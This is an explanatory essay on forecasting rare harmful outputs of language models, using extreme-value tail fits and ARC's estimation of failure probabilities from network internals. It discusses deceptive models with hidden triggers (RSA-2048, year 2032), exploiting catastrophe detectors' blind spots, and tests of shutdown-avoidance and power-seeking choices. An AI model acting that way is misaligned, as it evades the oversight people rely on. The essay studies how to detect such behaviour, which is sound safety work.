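Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with the largest values in a sample, models the shape of the distribution beyond the observed data. By its central theorem, if the maximum of independent draws, suitably shifted and rescaled, converges to a limiting distribution as the number of draws grows, that distribution has one of three forms.

Zhou (2026), in *Tail-Shape Estimation in LLM Evaluation Is Fragile*, gives the matching result for values above a high threshold. Among those values, the share that exceed the threshold by more than y approaches

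(1 + ξy/σ)^(−1/ξ),

where σ sets the scale and ξ the shape. If ξ is positive, the tail is heavy and very large values remain fairly common. If ξ is negative, the tail ends at a maximum. If ξ is zero, the expression becomes e^(−y/σ), and the largest values follow what statisticians call a Gumbel distribution. Each equal step up in the score then makes prompts rarer by the same factor, so a graph of the logarithm of the share against the score is a straight line, which a tester can extend.

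The theorem describes the tail only at sufficiently extreme values, and it doesn't specify how extreme they must be or which of the three forms applies.

### From scores to a forecast

In February 2025 Jones and colleagues applied this theory to language models. They convert each elicitation probability into a score,

ψ = −ln(−ln q),

which rises with q and can take any value. Converting back gives q = exp(−e^(−ψ)), which always lies between 0 and 1, so even a very long extrapolation cannot forecast an impossible probability.

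They then assume that the highest scores have a Gumbel tail. If S(ψ) is the share of prompts that score above ψ, this means

ln S(ψ) = aψ + b,

with a negative. They fit a and b by least squares to the ten highest scores in the test. Setting S to 1/n and solving gives the score that one prompt in n exceeds:

ψ(n) = −(ln n + b)/a.

(The paper prints this formula with the wrong sign before b.) Converting ψ(n) back to a probability gives Q(n).

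The reason given for expecting a Gumbel tail is an analogy with pretraining, where the logarithm of the loss falls roughly in a straight line as the logarithm of computing power rises. Drawing more prompts and keeping the worst is also a kind of optimisation. The analogy is only a motivation, so the case for the straight line depends on how well it forecasts.

The line gives three forecasts. Worst-query risk is the highest q among n prompts, and the forecast for it is Q(n). Behaviour frequency is the share of prompts whose q exceeds a chosen threshold, which they find by looking up where the line crosses it. Aggregate risk is the chance of at least one failure when the model answers each of n prompts once:

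1 − (1 − q₁)(1 − q₂)…(1 − qₙ).

To estimate it, they draw values of q at random, using the test results for ordinary prompts and the fitted line for the tail.

### A worked forecast

The numbers in this example are invented. A tester measures q for 1,000 prompts. The highest value is 2.1 in a billion, with a score of −2.996, and the tenth highest is 1.4 in 100 billion, with a score of −3.219. About one prompt in 1,000 therefore scores at least −2.996, and about one in 100 scores at least −3.219. If the eight scores in between lie on the same line, the score rises by 0.223 with each tenfold increase in n.

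A million prompts is three tenfold steps beyond the test, so the forecast score for the worst prompt is −2.996 + 3 × 0.223 = −2.327. This is a q of about one in 28,000, roughly 17,000 times the highest value in the test. The line also implies that one prompt in 3 million has a q above one in 10,000. Adding up the line's q values for the worst prompt, the second worst and so on gives a total risk of about one in 6,400 for the million prompts, over four times the risk from the worst prompt alone.

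Now suppose the true line passes through the same highest test score but rises 20% more slowly or 20% faster:

| Prompts in deployment | Worst q if the line rises 20% more slowly | Forecast | Worst q if it rises 20% faster | Ratio of highest to lowest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 1 in 18 million | 1 in 8.9 million | 1 in 4.4 million | 4 |
| 100,000 | 1 in 1.2 million | 1 in 360,000 | 1 in 120,000 | 10 |
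| 1 million | 1 in 120,000 | 1 in 28,000 | 1 in 7,800 | 16 |
| 10 million | 1 in 18,000 | 1 in 3,600 | 1 in 950 | 19 |

The error in the score grows in proportion to the number of tenfold steps. Behaviour frequency is even more sensitive, because a small change in the line's height greatly shifts the point where it crosses a threshold. The share of prompts with a q above one in 10,000 could be anywhere from one in 22 million to one in 790,000. An error of 20% is modest for ten points, since a slope estimated from the ten highest values has a standard error of about a third even if the tail is perfectly straight.

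### How accurate the forecasts were

Jones and colleagues first tested misuse, with 19 questions about dangerous chemicals and biological agents. For each question, a version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet that Anthropic had trained only to be helpful wrote 100,000 prompts designed to draw out the answer. The researchers tested the prompts on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Haiku and the pretrained model behind each.

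Measuring q by sampling would have taken many runs, so most of these tests used the probability that the model would reply with one fixed sentence containing the answer, which can be calculated in a single pass of the model. The tests of behaviour frequency used the probability of a key word, given the sentence up to that point, because these values were large enough to cross thresholds of 10% to 90%.

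The forecasts used tests of 100 to 1,000 prompts and were compared with results from larger sets of up to 90,000 prompts, or 500,000 for aggregate risk, drawn with repeats from the 100,000. The baseline forecast used the upper tail of a bell curve fitted to all the test scores.

In a second set of tests, Claude 3.5 Sonnet answered 107 two-option questions about seeking power, avoiding shutdown or copying itself elsewhere. These tests varied the system prompt, using 100,000 different sets of standing instructions that set up an assistant for a job such as sales or medicine. Here q was the probability of choosing the misaligned option.

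| Behaviour | Quantity forecast | Average error of the fitted line, as a factor | Average error of the bell curve, as a factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed harmful sentence | Worst-query risk | 47 | 235 |
| Key word in that sentence | Behaviour frequency | 6 | 4,500 |
| Fixed harmful sentence | Aggregate risk | 19 | 330 |
| Misaligned choice | Worst-query risk | 1.1 | 1.3 |
| Misaligned choice | Behaviour frequency | 11 | 12,500 |

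The line predicted behaviour frequency much better than the bell curve did, because the bell curve depends mostly on ordinary prompts and slightly underestimates the tail. Its advantage was smaller elsewhere. A developer would need forecasts for the questions where no test prompt had made the misaligned option the more likely one. On those questions, the average error in the worst probability was 0.14 for the line and 0.18 for the bell curve. On a measure that combined answers to ten questions, the two methods did about equally well.

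For the fixed sentences, 72% of worst-query forecasts were within a factor of ten of the truth, rising to 86% for forecasts from 900 prompts to 90,000. Since the average error was a factor of 47, the other 28% must have been wrong by an average factor of at least 2,500. Many of those errors would not matter in practice, because some of the probabilities were as low as one in 10⁴⁰, and a forecast thousands of times too high would still be negligible. The average absolute error was below 0.02, but this makes the forecasts look more accurate than they were, because the absolute error on a tiny probability can be small even when the forecast is wrong by a large factor.

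The line underestimated worst-query risk in 34% of cases, against 72% for the bell curve. It therefore tends to overestimate the risk, but the forecasts that were too low would still have given false reassurance. Much of the error came from which prompts happened to be in the test. When Jones and colleagues averaged the behaviour-frequency forecasts from many random tests of the same size, the typical error for the key words fell from a factor of 6 to 2.4, but a developer with only one test can't do this.

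The reported comparisons cover at most about three orders of magnitude. Going from 1,000 test prompts to the 2.5 billion messages that ChatGPT reportedly receives in a day would cover more than six. Jones and colleagues expect the method to extend to such volumes because doing so requires only slightly more extrapolation on a logarithmic graph. But nobody has checked a forecast over that range, and the worked example shows how much a modest error in slope can matter over a much smaller one.

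### When one sentence stands for every harmful reply

A model can word the same dangerous instructions in many ways, so the probability of one fixed sentence is always lower than the probability of a harmful reply in general. The two probabilities may also rank prompts differently, since a prompt that tends to produce a detailed numbered recipe may make a short plain sentence very unlikely.

Jones and colleagues tested how much this matters by sampling real replies from Claude 3.5 Haiku, usually 100 to each of 10,000 prompts, and counting those that contained the key word. The highest values again lay roughly on a line for many of the questions, though not all. Forecasts for the worst prompt were off by a factor of about 1.5 on average, compared with about 3 for reusing the highest value in the test. When the worst prompt failed less than half the time in the test but more than half the time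 in the larger set, the method predicted the change 75% of the time.

This is good evidence that the pattern isn't limited to fixed sentences, but the test was easier because the larger sets had at most 10,000 prompts and the failures were common enough to appear in 100 or 500 replies. Judging replies by the key word is also imperfect, because a reply that names an ingredient only to warn against it would count as a failure.

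Sampling has a further limit when q is small. *What Fixed-Rollout pass@k Evaluations Can Identify* (2026) shows that if a test draws 100 replies to every prompt, the counts determine only the averages of q, q², q³ and so on up to q¹⁰⁰, even with unlimited prompts. Two populations of prompts can agree on all of these averages and still differ in how many prompts would fail at least once in 10,000 attempts. Any forecast beyond 100 attempts therefore depends on an assumed shape for the distribution of q. *Efficient Prediction of pass@k Scaling in Large Language Models* (2025) makes such forecasts for up to 1,000 attempts per prompt, from budgets of 1 to 100, and checks them against 10,000 samples per prompt.

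### Whether real tails are straight

*Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (Schwarzer and Niekum, 2026) reports the most thorough later test of the method. It divides the forecast error into three parts: random variation in the test scores, curvature of the tail, and rare kinds of input missing from the test.

Chance alone usually makes the forecast too high. The method assigns a rarity to each of the ten highest scores in a way that makes the fitted line too steep on average. If the tail is perfectly straight, the average forecast from 44 test prompts for 891 deployment prompts equals the highest score expected among about 2,400 prompts. This bias probably explains some of the overestimates that Jones and colleagues found. Schwarzer and Niekum derive a correction that removes the bias but not the random error.

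Curvature can make the forecast too high or too low. Researchers tested eleven open models, with between 270 million and 32 billion weights, on real user messages that the WildChat dataset marks as toxic. They measured the probability that a model's reply would begin with an offensive word. For every model, the forecast from 44 test prompts was too low at some deployment sizes. At the deployment size where each model's forecast was worst, the true highest probability was typically between 5 and 246 times the forecast, with no clear trend across model sizes.

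These figures are pessimistic because the tests were tiny and each model's figure comes from its own worst case. Larger tests used 5,000 WildChat conversations to forecast the highest value among 50,000. The average forecast was too high for four of the five scores, including toxicity and reply length. The researchers suspect that several of these scores approach a ceiling, while the fitted line continues straight through it. A developer therefore can't assume that a safety margin in one direction covers the error.

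A neat line through the highest scores is also weak evidence that the tail is straight. Zhou estimated the tail's shape, ξ, for the toxicity of text from four open models. In a pilot with 2,000 prompts, adding noise to one model's inputs seemed to raise ξ by 0.28, and the data passed a standard test of fit. With 30,000 prompts, the difference shrank to 0.009. In another comparison, two models seemed to have different tails at one of five thresholds, but not at the neighbouring ones.

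After correcting for the toxicity scale's upper limit of 1, Zhou found values of ξ between −0.18 and 0. These are fairly close to the zero that Jones and colleagues assume for a different score. For two of the four models, the 95% range lay entirely below zero, which would make a straight-line forecast too high.

### Whether the tail belongs to the model or the prompts

For each question in the misuse tests, one model wrote every prompt from one instruction, so a smooth tail could partly reflect how that model varies its wording. The strongest evidence for this comes from Jones and colleagues, who compared prompts written by Claude 3.5 Sonnet with prompts written by the cheaper Claude 3.5 Haiku. In their published example, which used the same question and target for both models, the worst-query risk from Sonnet's prompts was higher and rose faster with the number of prompts.

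Forecasts can help a red team with a fixed budget choose between generating many prompts with a cheaper model and fewer with a better one. They picked the option with the higher worst-query risk 63% of the time, compared with 54% for always choosing the option that was more often right. When the two options differed by more than a factor of 100, the forecasts were right 79% of the time.

Eshra and colleagues found that failure rates changed up to 59-fold with the source of the prompts. They argue that a well-aligned model should keep severe behaviour rare whatever the source. The model matters too, since Schwarzer and Niekum's eleven models gave very different errors on the same collection of messages. A fitted line therefore describes one model on one population of prompts, and a developer who changes either needs to fit it again.

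### Prompts from a different population

Jones and colleagues assume that test and deployment prompts come from the same distribution. They suggest drawing the test prompts from past usage or a small trial release, but acknowledge that attackers adapt and that users find new applications.

A tiny difference between the test and deployment populations can make the forecast badly wrong. Schwarzer and Niekum prove this by building a deployment population from the test population, replacing two prompts in every N with prompts from a much riskier group. As N grows, two standard measures of the overall difference between the populations shrink towards zero, but the score that one deployment prompt in N exceeds can be higher than the corresponding test score by any chosen amount. In one of their experiments, drawing the test prompts only from the mildest family of attacks more than quadrupled the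 squared forecast error.

A developer can correct for some differences between the test population and deployment. If prompts at every high level of risk are at most ten times as common in deployment as in the test population, forecasting for 10n prompts instead of n corrects for this, though the usual errors of the forecast remain. The factor of ten is hard to justify, however. Jones and colleagues also propose updating the forecast during deployment, using the highest q so far as a measure of how close the model has come to a failure.

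### Triggers that leave no trace

Suppose that one prompt in 100,000 contains a trigger that makes failure nearly certain, and that the other prompts follow the line in the worked example. A test of 1,000 prompts has a 99% chance of containing no trigger. In that case, the ten highest test scores would be the same as if the trigger didn't exist, so the tester would fit the same line and forecast a worst q of one in 28,000 for a million prompts. But about ten of those million prompts would contain the trigger, and the worst q would be close to 1.

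Schwarzer and Niekum created this situation in a game where a small model must never reveal a password. An attack program had optimised 0.32% of the prompts to extract it. A test of 44 prompts usually contained none of these, while a deployment set of 891 contained about three, and the forecasts were badly wrong. Schwarzer and Niekum point out that no method can forecast accurately here if scores on common inputs carry little information about scores on rare ones.

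A red team can search for triggers directly. Jones and colleagues point out that a search makes different assumptions from a forecast, so using both is safer than relying on either alone. A test also gives an upper bound on how common an unseen kind of prompt is. By the rule of three, a kind absent from 1,000 random prompts probably makes up less than 0.3% of the population, but a deployment with a million prompts could still include up to 3,000 of that kind.

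Schwarzer and Niekum propose changing the model instead. They repeatedly split a collection of prompts into a small test set and a large deployment set, and train the model to reduce the error in forecasting from the first to the second. In the password game, this training cut the squared forecast error about 60-fold on new passwords and also made leaks far less likely. Their first attempts on the toxic WildChat messages badly damaged the models' replies. A gentler version left nearly all ordinary replies normal and cut the squared error by a factor of 3.2.

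The training collections contained the same kinds of rare prompt as the final tests, so the model could learn to handle them. If a kind of trigger is missing from both the training collection and the test, this training does not directly target the model's response to it, and the forecast will still leave it out.

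## Estimating from a model's internals, without finding a failure

A forecast from test scores misses any trigger that doesn't affect those scores. The mechanism that responds to the trigger must still be in the model's weights, so anyone with access to them could in principle examine it. In 2024 the Alignment Research Center proposed estimating the probability of a catastrophe from the structure of the network, even when nobody can find an input that causes one. In *Low probability estimation*, a talk on the centre's work, Hilton (2025) gave the example of a model that behaves normally until it detects that the year is 2032. An analysis of the weights might reveal this trigger even if tests in earlier years did not.

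The set-up has three parts. A model M receives an input x and proposes an action M(x). An input distribution D gives the frequency of each input. A catastrophe detector C, also a neural network, outputs 1 if the action would cause large-scale harm and 0 otherwise. The aim is to estimate

P(C(M(x)) = 1) for a random x from D.

Because C takes M's output as its input, the two form one larger network that ends in a 0 or a 1.

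Suppose the detector outputs 1 only if an action scores too high in 20 separate respects at once. By studying M, a researcher might identify a feature of its internal activity that produces each high score. If each feature is active on 1% of inputs and the features are independent, the probability of a catastrophe is

(1/100)²⁰ = 10⁻⁴⁰.

Such a probability is too small to measure by running the model and waiting for a failure. But 10,000 runs would measure each 1% rate with a relative error of about 10%, which gives the product an error of roughly 45%.

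### Passing a distribution through the network

A neural network works in layers. Each layer turns one list of numbers, called activations, into another. An ordinary run passes a single list through the network, whereas the centre's method passes an approximate description of all the lists that the input distribution would produce:

1. The program starts with a description of the input distribution.
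2. At each layer, it calculates an approximate description of the layer's output from the description of its input.
3. At the end, the probability that the last description gives to an output of 1 is the estimate.

The simplest useful description is a multivariate Gaussian, a bell curve in many dimensions. It consists of a mean for each activation, collected in a vector μ, and a covariance for each pair, collected in a matrix Σ. Where a layer multiplies its input by a matrix of weights W and adds a constant vector b, the update is exact:

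μ′ = Wμ + b and Σ′ = WΣWᵀ.

Between these steps, networks apply a nonlinear function such as ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. The result is no longer Gaussian, so the program calculates its mean and covariance as accurately as it can and continues with a Gaussian that has that mean and covariance.

A single activation shows what this approximation loses. If the activation follows a standard Gaussian, then after ReLU its mean is 0.40 and its standard deviation is 0.58. A Gaussian with that mean and standard deviation gives a 25% chance of a negative value, which ReLU never produces. It also gives about a 4 in a million chance that the activation exceeds 3, which is about 320 times lower than the true chance of 1.35 in 1,000. This error appears after one step, even though the mean is exactly right.

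Another option is to describe the activations as a sum of features that switch on independently. This suits rare combinations better, but a program that chooses features for how well they describe typical activity may miss the ones that matter for rare behaviours. The Alignment Research Center gives the example of a "lethality" feature, which could be very informative about catastrophes but almost useless for describing ordinary inputs.

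### When the parts are not independent

Multiplying the rates of the 20 features is correct only if the features are independent. If they all respond to the same thing and always switch on together, the true probability is 1% and the estimate is too low by a factor of 10³⁸. The estimate can also be too high, because the catastrophe is impossible if two of the features never occur together.

Dependence can also come from the way the network computes. Thomas Read, one of the centre's collaborators, devised a two-layer example. The first layer calculates h(x), a complicated function that equals 1 for half of all inputs and 0 for the rest, and passes on both x and h(x). The second layer calculates h(x) again from x and outputs 1 if the two values match. They always match, so the network always outputs 1.

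A program that describes one layer at a time would get this wrong. It can't track how such a complicated function depends on x, so after the first layer it treats h(x) as a coin flip unrelated to x. When the second layer calculates h(x) again, the program treats the result as another coin flip and estimates a 50% chance that the two match. If a network did this with 40 different functions and output 1 only when every pair matched, the program would estimate a probability of about one in a trillion for an event that always happens.

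Here the solution is to notice that both layers do the same calculation and count it as one coin flip. That requires describing the whole network at once, which raises another problem. If the description includes only activations that some real input could produce, the estimate is exact for some set of inputs. It can then be above zero only if that set contains a failure, so the researcher is searching for failures again. If the description also includes impossible combinations of activations, a network that checks its own consistency will appear to have some chance of failing checks that it always passes. The centre's tentative answer was to track only summary quantities, such as means and correlations, without requiring that any complete distribution have those values.

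### Tests on small language models

Wu and Hilton compared simple versions of these ideas with importance sampling on three transformer language models, with one, two and four layers. Instead of the probability of a catastrophe, they estimated how often a chosen token would be the model's top prediction for the next token. The model always picked its top prediction, so only the inputs were random. They came from eight distributions that specified how likely each token was at each position. One, for example, produced strings of hexadecimal characters.

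To find the true probabilities, they ran the models on 2³² (about 4.3 billion) random inputs from each distribution. The target tokens had probabilities between one in 100,000 and one in a billion. The most common would appear about 43,000 times, which gives a precise reference value. The rarest would appear only about four times, so their reference values could easily be wrong by half.

Two of the methods use importance sampling to search for inputs that produce the target. *Independent Token Gradient Importance Sampling* uses gradients to estimate how much each possible token at each position raises the target's score, or logit. It then samples the tokens that raise it more with higher probability, choosing the token at each position independently. *Metropolis–Hastings Importance Sampling* changes an input step by step and samples inputs that give the target a high logit more often. It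 can therefore find tokens that raise the logit only in combination.

The other two methods, which Wu and Hilton call activation extrapolation, work without finding such an input. *Gaussian Logit Difference* measures the gap between the highest logit and the target's logit, which is zero when the target is the top prediction. It fits a bell curve to the gaps from ordinary inputs and calculates how much of the curve lies at or below zero. For example, if the gap averaged 10 with a standard deviation of 2, zero would be five standard deviations below the average, and the estimate would be about 3 in 10 million.

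*Quadratic Logit Decomposition* uses the activations from which the model calculates its logits. It splits each input's activations into a part along a direction that favours the target and the rest. It then combines the first part from each input with the second part from each of the others, and counts how many combinations would make the target the top prediction. 65,536 inputs give about 4.3 billion combinations, so the estimate can be above zero even if none of the inputs produced the target.

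This method relies on the two parts being independent. It first rescales the activations to make them uncorrelated, but uncorrelated quantities can still depend on each other. For instance, a number that is equally likely to be −1, 0 or 1 is uncorrelated with its square, even though it determines the square.

To compare the methods, Wu and Hilton used the Itakura–Saito loss. For a true probability p and an estimate e, it is

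p/e − ln(p/e) − 1.

The loss is zero for an exact estimate, 1.4 for one that is ten times too high and 6.7 for one that is ten times too low, so it penalises underestimates more than overestimates. An estimate of zero has an infinite loss, so each estimate e was adjusted to a·eᶜ + b before scoring. The constants a, b and c were fitted separately for each method, using known true probabilities.

Both kinds of method beat plain sampling. Importance sampling, which searches for failing inputs, generally did better than activation extrapolation, which doesn't need them.

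A later test on the same models and distributions gave a different ranking. Parulekar and Liu objected to the adjustment because it requires the true probabilities, which a developer would not have. They replaced the loss with one that stays finite when an estimate is zero and penalises underestimates by an adjustable amount. They also introduced a method that applies splitting to activations instead of prompts. It scores a set of activations by how close they bring the target to being the top prediction, and it replaces the input distribution with one fitted to ordinary activations.

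When overestimates and underestimates counted about equally, the new method had the lowest loss on the one-layer and four-layer models and roughly tied with Quadratic Logit Decomposition on the two-layer model. Both did better than importance sampling, which gave many estimates of zero. When underestimates counted much more, Quadratic Logit Decomposition beat the new method because Quadratic Logit Decomposition tended to overestimate, especially for the rarest tokens. So the best method depends on how much worse an underestimate is than an overestimate, and importance sampling's original lead depended partly on the scoring.

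The new method also assumes that activations follow a heavy-tailed distribution. In preliminary tests, using a Gaussian instead typically made the loss about five times as high. Even the heavy-tailed version greatly underestimated the probability of some tokens, most visibly for the hexadecimal strings. Parulekar and Liu attribute this to a poor fit in the tails.

*Optimizing Importance Sampling Methods for Rare Output Estimation in LLMs* (2026) adds a standard technique called delayed acceptance to the Metropolis–Hastings method to reduce the computation needed to search for inputs. A quick approximate test rejects unpromising changes to an input, and the program does the full calculation only for changes that pass. A second test corrects for the approximation, so the chain still visits inputs in the right proportions. Each step takes less computation on average, but the method still has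 to reach an input that produces the target.

### Training against the estimate

A developer who can estimate the probability of a catastrophe can also train the model to lower the estimate. The Alignment Research Center's *Competing with sampling* (2025) describes adjusting the model to make catastrophe less likely while a second process adjusts the input distribution to make it more likely.

Ordinary adversarial training is a special case of this, in which the distribution consists of inputs that a red team has found and the estimate comes from running the model on them. With a better estimator, the red team could propose a broad class of inputs that it suspects might cause failures. Training could then reduce the estimated probability of failure across the whole class, even if nobody could find a failing example.

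Although importance sampling was more accurate, Wu and Hilton remained interested in activation extrapolation because importance sampling provides nothing to train on when the sample contains no failures. Its estimate is a weighted count of the failures in the sample, so lowering it means correcting the model on those inputs, which is essentially adversarial training. If there are no failures, the estimate is already zero.

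An estimate based on internal features doesn't have this limit. If pᵢ is the rate of feature i in the 20-feature example, the logarithm of the estimate is

ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln p₂₀.

Halving the rate of any one feature halves the estimate. Each feature is active on 1% of inputs, so training includes plenty of examples of each one, even though it will never include an input where all 20 are active at once.

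Training against the estimate could lower it without making the model safer. Suppose training halves the rate of every feature but also makes the features switch on together. The estimate falls about a millionfold, to 10⁻⁴⁶, while the true probability of catastrophe rises from 10⁻⁴⁰ to 0.5%. Matolcsi (2025) raises this general concern in *Low Probability Estimation*. He used to work at the centre and is now one of the most detailed critics of its plans. He still thinks research on training against such estimates could be useful if it used far simpler tools than the centre has in mind.

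### Whether the detector can be trusted

The calculation also depends on the catastrophe detector. The Alignment Research Center suggests having a weaker, trusted model examine the stronger model's proposed actions. To compensate for its weakness, developers could give it more time, let it query the stronger model about each part of a proposal and let it run experiments to check the answers. It could also flag anything it can't interpret.

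Such a detector could be useful even if it recognised only a small share of catastrophic actions. The estimate would be too low, but it would still be higher for a model that sometimes took such actions than for a harmless one. A kind of catastrophe that the detector could never recognise would be a more serious problem. A model could exploit this weakness by taking only actions of that kind, and the estimate would stay at zero.

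The detector could also raise false alarms, because some harmless actions might fool it, much as slightly altered images can fool image classifiers. If harmless models proposed such actions more often than a deceptive model revealed its deception, the estimate could not distinguish the two kinds of model.

The Alignment Research Center's proposed remedy is mechanistic anomaly detection, which would distinguish harmless actions from those the model designed to look harmless. *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* (2026), a personal account by one of the centre's researchers, acknowledges that nobody has yet turned the idea into a precise mathematical conjecture and that the work is mostly on hold.

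### Triggers that nobody can produce in advance

A deceptive model could also choose a trigger that no tester can produce. Matolcsi recalls an example from Christiano in which a model behaves well until it sees the prime factors of RSA-2048, a published 617-digit number that nobody has factorised. The model could easily check the factors by multiplying them. A red team doesn't know the factors, so it can't include them in its inputs, and a random number of the right length has less than a one in 10³⁰⁷ chance of being one of them.

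Even a perfect estimator would therefore give a negligible risk on any distribution that the red team could construct, and training to reduce that estimate would hardly affect the model's plan. Yet once someone factorised the number and published the result, the model could easily encounter the trigger in real inputs, for which the estimate would be useless.

The centre accepts that its present methods can't handle this case. It hopes eventually to understand the input distribution as well as the model does, so that if a model expects to meet a certain trigger, the estimate will reflect that. Matolcsi knows of no worked-out proposal for this, and writes that after a year at the centre he still could not explain what it means here to know as much as the model. He argues that if it means extracting the model's own belief about when its trigger will appear, the problem is the older one of getting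 a deceptive model to reveal what it believes, and passing distributions through layers doesn't help with that.

He finds a similar difficulty with ordinary inputs. Suppose a model behaves catastrophically when a prompt is extremely untrue, extremely unnecessary and extremely unkind, and each property appears in two of 10,000 test prompts. All three would occur together about 8 times in a trillion if the properties were independent, but 2 times in 10,000, or 25 million times as often, if they always occurred together. The true rate depends on how people write, and the model's weights may not contain that information.

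According to Matolcsi, the centre replies that an estimator only has to account for correlations that the model itself has learned. He considers this reasonable for detecting a model that plans to misbehave, but sees little use in it for accidental faults, because a model probably has no information about how often users will provoke strange behaviour.

A model's weights may also be impossible to analyse. Most cryptographers believe that a program can be scrambled so thoroughly that no efficient method can learn more from its code than from running it. If a model's weights concealed a trigger this way, no efficient study of the finished network would reveal it. The centre proposes to watch the training process instead and record each piece of structure as it forms.

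It explains the idea with logical formulas. Suppose a model fails whenever its input, read as a list of true and false values, satisfies a formula with many clauses such as "x₁ or not x₃ or x₄". Nobody knows an efficient way to count the inputs that satisfy a long formula of this kind. But each clause with three different variables holds for seven-eighths of all inputs, so treating the C clauses as independent gives an estimate of (7/8)^C for the share of inputs that satisfy the formula. In one small example from the centre, with three clauses and five variables, the estimate is 67% and the true share is 62.5% (20 of 32 inputs).

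For a formula chosen at random, it may be impossible to improve much on this estimate. If training had selected the formula because an unusually large share of inputs satisfied it, the estimate could be far too low. But a program monitoring training could record the information about the formula that training used, and correct the estimate. A developer could try this with its own models, but not with a model whose training it never observed.

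Matolcsi doubts most whether the method can work at all for real language models. He imagines giving ChatGPT ten random dictionary words and estimating the probability that it writes at least 100 words ending in "I want to kill you". A reply could reach this ending by very many unlikely routes, and he sees no way to add up their probabilities. The centre usually answers that it doesn't need precise figures for accidents like this, only a way to notice when a model might deliberately choose a catastrophic action.

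### The matching sampling principle

In 2025 the centre narrowed its aim to matching the accuracy of plain sampling, a goal that is easier to check. Sampling can estimate any network's average output, and its accuracy is well understood. The matching sampling principle is the conjecture that analysing a network's structure can always give an estimate at least as accurate for the same amount of computation. Hilton presented the principle as a formal definition of mechanistic interpretability, the study of how neural networks compute their outputs.

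The estimator receives the network's weights, an error tolerance ε and an explanation of the network's structure, which may be about as long as the list of weights. It must then meet three conditions:

- It takes no longer than about 1/ε² runs of the network.
- Its squared error is at most ε² times the variance of the network's output, which is the expected squared error from averaging 1/ε² random runs.
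- It is mechanistic.

The centre has no exact definition of "mechanistic", but its working rule is that an estimate must never rely on untested inputs behaving like tested ones. Suppose a network takes n-bit inputs, a simple analysis suggests an average output of zero, and the network outputs 1 on each of 100 test inputs. A sampling method would estimate the average as 1. A mechanistic method would estimate it as 100/2ⁿ, counting the 100 known outputs and keeping the average of zero for the rest, because nothing found in the network's structure suggests that they are also 1. This seems perverse for an ordinary network, but it is a sensible precaution when a deceptive network might behave differently on untested inputs.

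An explanation that simply contains the answer would satisfy the principle as stated so far. The full version therefore requires one explanation to work for many randomly chosen questions about the network. No human has to understand the explanation, because only the estimator uses it.

An explanation is useful only if someone can find it, so the centre also proposes a stronger version, in which a second program monitors the network's training and builds the explanation in time proportional to the training time. If this took as long as training, it would double the cost, which the centre considers a small expense for avoiding a catastrophe.

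Matching plain sampling would not be enough for rare failures. If a failure has a probability of one in a billion, an estimate from 10,000 runs is typically off by about 3 in 10 million, or 300 times the probability itself. An estimator that always returned zero would be more accurate. The centre hopes that a method able to match sampling on every network would do far better on trained networks, because they have more structure to exploit. For example, if a catastrophe required three independent conditions, each with a probability of one in a million, an estimator that used this independence could estimate the combined probability of 10⁻¹⁸ from about 3 million runs, while plain sampling would need about 10¹⁸.

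### Results for random networks

The centre's main result so far came in May 2026, in *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (Wu, Lecomte and colleagues, 2026; this is Wilson Wu, not the Wu who worked with Hilton on rare tokens). It concerns multilayer perceptrons, networks that alternate between multiplying by a matrix of weights and applying a function such as ReLU. The weights were random and the inputs followed a standard bell curve. The task was to estimate each network's average output without running any inputs through it.

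Cumulant propagation extends the Gaussian description. Cumulants are quantities of increasing order that summarise a distribution. The first-order cumulants are the means, and the second-order ones are the variances and covariances. Those of third and higher order measure departures from a Gaussian, so they are zero when the distribution is Gaussian. Tracking some of these higher-order cumulants corrects part of the error that the Gaussian description introduces at every ReLU.

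The method suits wide networks because each input to a ReLU is a sum of many small contributions, which makes it close to Gaussian. For a network of width n, tracking cumulants up to order K gives a squared error that shrinks in proportion to 1/nᴷ. Combinations that involve the same neuron more than once stay large however wide the network is, so the researchers added corrections for them. When they left these corrections out, the error no longer shrank with width.

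They prove that the best version of the method reaches a squared error of ε² in time proportional to n/ε², while plain sampling takes time proportional to n²/ε², so the saving grows with the network's width n. The proof covers networks of fixed depth with polynomial functions in place of ReLU, requires ε to be small enough, and holds on average over random weights.

In experiments with ReLU networks of width 256, the researchers compared the estimates with averages from about 17 billion runs. The best versions outperformed plain sampling by a factor of around 1,000 in networks with two hidden layers and 10 to 100 in networks with four. With eight hidden layers, the versions that tracked cumulants up to fourth order did worse than sampling. The theory predicts that greater width would restore the advantage, but the problem remains unsolved for very deep networks.

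One experiment tested rare events by replacing the last ReLU with a function that outputs 1 when its input exceeds 3 and 0 otherwise, so that the average output depended on small probabilities. The estimator used about as much computation as 5,695 ordinary runs. With that many runs, plain sampling is less accurate than guessing zero once the probability falls below about one in 5,700. The estimator's relative error was still under 30% for probabilities of about one in 570,000, where plain sampling would need over 6 million runs to do as well. The estimator beat every comparison method until the probability was close to one in 57 million.

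This is good evidence that analysing a network can work better than testing it for rare events, and that the advantage can grow as the events become rarer. But the network was random rather than trained, so the experiment does not show whether the method could find a trigger that training had built into the weights. The comparison also counts only arithmetic operations, while other steps take up most of the running time in the researchers' current software.

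Wu and colleagues also used such an estimate to train a network of width 8 to imitate a random network of width 16. They used gradient descent on the estimated difference between the two networks, without running either on any samples. This worked, but slightly less efficiently than ordinary training. They suggest that the estimates may have become less accurate as the network learned, because the method has good guarantees only for random weights. They argue that such training could teach a model to avoid a dangerous event it has never encountered, but they have not yet demonstrated this.

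### What trained networks would require

The centre plans to separate a trained network's weights into a structured part that training has selected and a remainder that behaves as if it were random. Cumulant propagation could then handle the remainder, and an explanation recorded during training would describe the structure. The *Mike's-Eye View* acknowledges that little of this exists. It says that the centre does not fully understand any non-trivial problem that involves identifying structure and using it, and that "continued failure will be a huge red flag".

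The closest attempt is for a network with one very wide hidden layer, where training adjusts only the final set of weights. Cumulant propagation isn't expected to work even here, because training can make the high-order cumulants larger than the low-order ones, so ignoring them may cause large errors. In 2025 the Alignment Research Center reported substantial progress on a different method for this case, but no complete solution. It has since started a public contest with the company AIcrowd to improve its algorithms. So far the contest covers only random networks.

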